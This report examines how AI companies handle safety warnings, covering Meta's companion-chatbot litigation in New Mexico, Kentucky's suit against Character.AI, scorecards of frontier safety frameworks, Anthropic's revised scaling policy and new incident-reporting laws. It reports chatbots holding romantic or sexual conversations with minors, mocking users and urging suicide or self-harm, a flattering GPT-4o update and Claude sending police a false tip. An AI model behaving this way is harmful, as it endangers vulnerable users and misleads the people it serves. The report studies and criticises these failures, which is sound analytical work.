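New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released chatbots for companionship in early 2024. They became part of the case in November 2025, when a judge told Meta to produce records about them, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). A Reuters report carried by Newsmax describes internal Meta emails and messages that a court filing made public in January 2026.

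In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic AI companions under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed because "it sexualizes minors". The next month, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg also opposed letting adults create such companions and wanted to block at least younger teenagers from having explicit conversations. He seems to have agreed with the safety staff on these points, whether or not they persuaded him.

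Staff had less success on other points. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg believed that the "narrative should be framed around ... general principles of choice and non-censorship". He wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentions "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18.

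Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a backlash.

New Mexico alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. But Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so the case against him relies on what other people wrote about his views. Employees trying to end an argument sometimes cite a chief executive's decision, and they may exaggerate what was decided.

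Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

Stone's reply is a good answer to the claim that Zuckerberg ignored every warning. "Less restrictive than proposed" could also refer only to adults. But Stone does not address parental controls or non-explicit romantic conversations. The proposal that Zuckerberg thought too restrictive would help establish what he rejected, and Meta presumably has it.

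The principle of choice also fits the decisions poorly. It reasonably supports letting adults talk about sex with a chatbot. But for teenagers, parental controls would have given parents a choice, and the employee's message suggests that Meta refused to offer them. The word "narrative" may mean that the meeting was about how to present the policy rather than how to choose it. The summary reports the framing and the preference for fewer restrictions together, so it does not show which came first.

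Meta's restrictions also seem to have failed in practice. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters. In August, Reuters reported that under the company's official guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. In the March 2024 messages, however, employees were already discussing romantic chatbots for minors, which makes a simple drafting error less likely.

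NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that the state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time. "Up to" implies that 67% was the worst result, so the overall rate may have been much lower.

Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version. That was about 22 months after the messages on parental controls, but only five months after the Reuters report on its guidelines and shortly before the trial. Bad publicity may have prompted the removal, which the safety staff had been unable to bring about.

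### How the New Mexico case ended

Meta lost both phases of the trial. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, a total of $375 million.

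On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares) and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that Meta must also prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a child.

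Neither decision settles whether Zuckerberg overruled his staff. Most of the evidence concerned Facebook and Instagram. Biedscheid's findings of fact contain one short paragraph on chatbots. It relies on an expert's testimony about how people can misuse them and does not mention the staff objections.

Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would appeal. By 26 August it had not appealed, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to delay payment, according to Searchlight New Mexico. The two awards total $942 million. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the company earned that much in less than six days. The required product changes may matter more to Meta than the money.

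No settlement covers the New Mexico case. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 other states over addictive features on Facebook and Instagram (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Texas made a separate deal. Torrez regrets that the agreement lacks New Mexico's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico under an October verdict is for deceiving Facebook users about privacy (PBS News, 2026, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*).

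### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026 and filed an unredacted version of its complaint in October. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked the user's mental health and urged suicide.

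The email is good evidence that Character.AI received a serious warning, but not that any executive read it. Kentucky also alleges that chatbots encouraged other users to harm or starve themselves, and cites transcripts from 2025. It is unclear how people produced these chats. A reply that an investigator got after hours of provoking a chatbot would suggest a less common danger than the same reply to a child in an ordinary conversation.

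Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The settlement left her allegations undecided, and Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, according to the Tennessee Attorney General, who has joined other states in a filing in the bankruptcy case. A company that may go bankrupt before it has to pay for a harm has less financial reason to prevent it.

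### Safety staff without the final say

| | OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge | Meta's companions | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Investigators and, according to press reports, leaders | The heads of child safety, global safety and global policy | At least the help centre |
| Who decided | Disputed | Zuckerberg, according to employees' messages | Unknown |
| Which frame prevailed | Privacy, in press reports; reputation, in the plaintiffs' allegations | Choice and non-censorship, in the meeting summary | Engagement, in Kentucky's allegations |
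| Best evidence | Press reports from unnamed employees | Internal documents | A user's email |

Meta appears to have gone ahead despite Clegg's email, even though he was a senior executive and framed the risk as one to Meta's reputation, which should interest any chief executive. His email is an exception to the idea that safety staff fail to persuade executives because they cannot describe risks in terms executives care about.

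If the accounts about OpenAI and Meta are right, the warnings reached people higher in the hierarchy, so a better reporting channel would have changed little. The safety staff needed more authority, such as the right to refer a user to the police without a lawyer's approval.

Investigators with that authority would have their own bias, toward reporting too often, because people would blame them for failing to report a future killer, while the family of a harmless teenager might never learn who had sent the police. A more modest rule would leave the decision with executives but require them to write down why they rejected a recommendation. Such a record would resolve much of what is now in dispute about Tumbler Ridge, and a company's lawyers might advise against keeping one for that reason.

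## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk policies and disclosures

Lawsuits reveal only the decisions that somebody sued over. Several research groups have instead checked many companies' public documents against one list of questions. These reviews include companies that have had no scandal, so they avoid selecting cases by outcome. But they can assess only what a company has published, and the company may do more or less than it says.

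### Who may challenge management

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the 12 companies that had published a framework. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who governs the process. One researcher gave each initial score, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, and two others reviewed it.

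Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not entirely due to an impossibly high standard. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score would be 75%.

| What the policy provides | Highest score | Other companies |
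|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| Someone to challenge management's decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | OpenAI scored 25% |

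OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the policy left unclear whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. Doing both is hard because people tend to favour choices they have already made.

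The companies also differ in how they report risks to their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer receive full reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Full reports leave less room for uncertainty absorption than a spoken summary like the one NASA's managers heard about Columbia. At Amazon, if staff find that a model has crossed a threshold, they tell the security chief, the lawyers and the senior vice president whose team built the model. xAI and Cohere scored 0% for reporting to senior management and the board.

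None of the policies gives outsiders enough information to work out the company's action threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

These scores call for some caution. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. SaferAI's researchers checked whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Companies also don't always keep their promises. xAI's policy committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

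A more basic problem is that the policies cover only catastrophes. OpenAI and Meta consider whether a risk is severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy before they include it. The risk that a chatbot gradually makes its users more dependent would be unlikely to meet these criteria. Even a policy with a perfect score might not have led OpenAI to delay its flattering GPT-4o update or Meta to give parents control over its companion chatbots.

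### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

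Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on information about rivals' private work, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless.

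The argument about rivals has some merit. Suppose five companies sell models that could help the same attacker, who needs only one model. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, but if all five withdrew theirs, the attacker would get no help. The policy's answer is regulation that covers every company. Until that exists, each company can use the same reasoning to justify continuing to sell its model.

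In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as abandoning a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. That is fair, although the version that Stelling and colleagues scored already allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic explained its revision at length. Google DeepMind, by contrast, gave no clear justification when it replaced the names of three internal review councils with "appropriate governance function".

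Anthropic replaced the old promise with some checks. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify those risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust must approve the report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive outside the scaling officer's chain of command. However, the policy requires outside review of a risk report only when it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

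Later revisions made smaller changes. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. On 29 April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, AI companies made eight broader voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as safety testing, security and research into social harms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments to score all 16 companies that signed. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

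The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after most of the others. The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the files that someone would need to steal in order to copy a model. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies all fell short of full marks and so could not have raised the average above 21%.)

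OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top scorers, both failed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Safety staff in the disputes at OpenAI and Meta seem to have lacked authority, so this indicator may be more informative about delays in responding to warnings than the overall score.

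A zero in this study often means that a company published nothing about a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. High scores can also be uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

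The scoring involved a lot of judgment too. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. Two people guessing "yes" or "no" at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and the whole group settled the disputed scores by discussion.

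Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely reported tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. Google gave results only with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, but did not report how well the finished models resisted misuse. Readers need the results with safeguards to judge how well the safeguards work, and the results without them to judge how much harm is possible if somebody defeats them.

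### The risks that large companies name

Most companies that use AI do not develop advanced models and have no frontier safety framework. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked the classifications.

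Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. The 100 largest most often named discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), and fraud and scams (29%). Only 6% mentioned overreliance on AI or its unsafe use, the category closest to the harms alleged in the chatbot lawsuits. None mentioned companies racing to release AI at the expense of safety.

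Saeri and colleagues also compared these answers with the judgments of 272 experts. The risks that experts considered most severe were no more likely than other risks to appear in company documents. Companies in more vulnerable sectors named more of the relevant risks, but even when experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that sector did not mention it 77% of the time.

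A company that does not disclose a risk may still be acting on it. In the study, 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three must have been doing something about risks they did not name. A company can also list a risk in its annual report to protect itself from shareholders' lawsuits and do nothing else about it. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

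### Future catastrophe and present harm

Critics argue that AI companies study the wrong dangers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors, then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks from products in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical errors and copyright violations.

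About 4% of the companies' papers covered these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. About a third of the companies' papers on these risks concerned accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors, which paying customers notice. Excluding papers on accuracy, the shares are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. The companies produced the equivalent of six papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

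The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, against 12% for the universities, but concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Strauss and colleagues blame this focus on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely catastrophes. The data can't separate these causes, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. It also misses unpublished research by the companies, which have better data than anyone else on how people use their products.

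Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who asked for more research when evidence mounted against cigarettes. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, he argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only people able to control the technology. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating their warnings about extinction and praising voluntary rules.

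This sequence of events suggests a motive but does not establish one. Executives who sincerely wanted a moratorium might still have refused to stop alone, for the reason Anthropic later gave. Calling a product a threat to civilisation is also a risky way to avoid regulation, as California has since passed a law aimed at catastrophic risks. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. Unlike the case against the tobacco companies, his argument does not rest on internal documents.

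Catastrophic risks and present harms to users can both be real, and some companies have accepted setbacks to address the catastrophic ones, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. Anthropic says in its policy that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important". Accepting a setback is better evidence of sincerity than a speech or a policy. But the weaker criticism still holds, because a company can sincerely fear a future catastrophe and give too little attention to users it is harming now.

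Companies' formal disclosures have the opposite emphasis from the executives' speeches. Saeri and colleagues found that, of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI acts against human goals. However, their sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded and whose heads signed the best-known warning about extinction.

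### Duties that could shorten delay

Legal duties could make companies act on warnings sooner, and there is some evidence from emissions reporting that disclosure rules change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government made them report them. But emissions are much easier to measure than neglected warnings.

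SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency within 15 days of discovering it. Developers must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are not public. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

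California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Tumbler Ridge shooting and Claude's false tip to the police would probably not qualify. The European definition includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, so it might cover a suicide linked to a chatbot.

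A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it, so it would have met a 15-day deadline. California asks for the date of the incident. If it also asked when the company first became aware of the problem, as the FDA does for recalls, researchers could measure how long AI companies take to respond.

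SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Neither law clearly protects someone who reports a lawful decision with serious but not catastrophic risks. For example, the OpenAI investigators who reportedly wanted to alert the police about one user might have had no breach to report.

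California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine would give a company little reason to accept a delay it expected to cost $20 million. The rule may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that writes "we may pause" is harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause".

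Outside evaluators could learn of a warning before it becomes an incident. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These are real concessions, since all 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But an evaluator who can publish a report but cannot stop a launch will speed up a company's response only if its leaders care about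 the findings.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody was responsible for checking them, and auditors could fill that gap if they publish their findings. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to apply.
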